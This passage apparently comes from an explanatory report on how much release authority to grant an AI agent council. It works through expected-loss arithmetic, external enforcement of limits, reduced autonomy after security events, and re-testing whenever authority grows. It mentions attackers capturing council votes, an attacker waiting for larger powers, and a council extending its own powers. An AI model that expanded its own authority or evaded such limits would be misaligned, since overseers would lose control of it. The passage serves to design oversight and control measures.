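Suppose the council can release a change to only 1% of customers, and the company can reverse it within an hour at a cost of $200. If attackers make 100 attempts a year and 4.9% succeed, the company loses about $980 a year. The test with 60 clean attempts may then be enough. If each success instead destroyed records worth $1 million, the company would lose about $4.9 million a year at the same success rate.

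This argument for limited authority holds only if something outside the council enforces the limit. Otherwise, an attacker who wins one vote can remove it. Someone must also notice harm soon enough to reverse it, and the total damage from many small decisions must stay bounded. The council must not decide whether to extend its own powers.

Both reports support matching the evidence required to the authority an agent is given. The Singapore companion report advises setting release criteria according to an agent's autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of its work, along with rules for updating or withdrawing the agent. It treats approval as something the company must keep reassessing. It describes a practice from Amazon's cloud business that automatically reduces an agent's autonomy after a security event. Similarly, a suspicious vote could suspend the council's release power until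 a person has investigated.

Reid and colleagues raise the open question of whether an agent could be evaluated more like an apprentice, with evidence building up over time. They add that nobody can punish an AI agent or hold it to account as they could an apprentice. Their report doesn't commit the Australian government to any course of action.

A growing record can also mislead the company, because an attacker may wait until the council controls large releases. Whenever the council gains authority, it therefore needs a new test at the new stakes, with an attacker whose budget reflects what a successful attack would now be worth.

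Powers to take irreversible actions are the hardest to justify this way. If one irreversible deletion would cost $10 million, even the 0.1% upper bound from 2,995 clean attempts allows an expected loss of up to $10,000 per attempt. That bound also assumes the attacker doesn't learn from earlier attempts. The company would do better to keep a backup, which makes the deletion reversible, or to leave the decision outside the council's powers.
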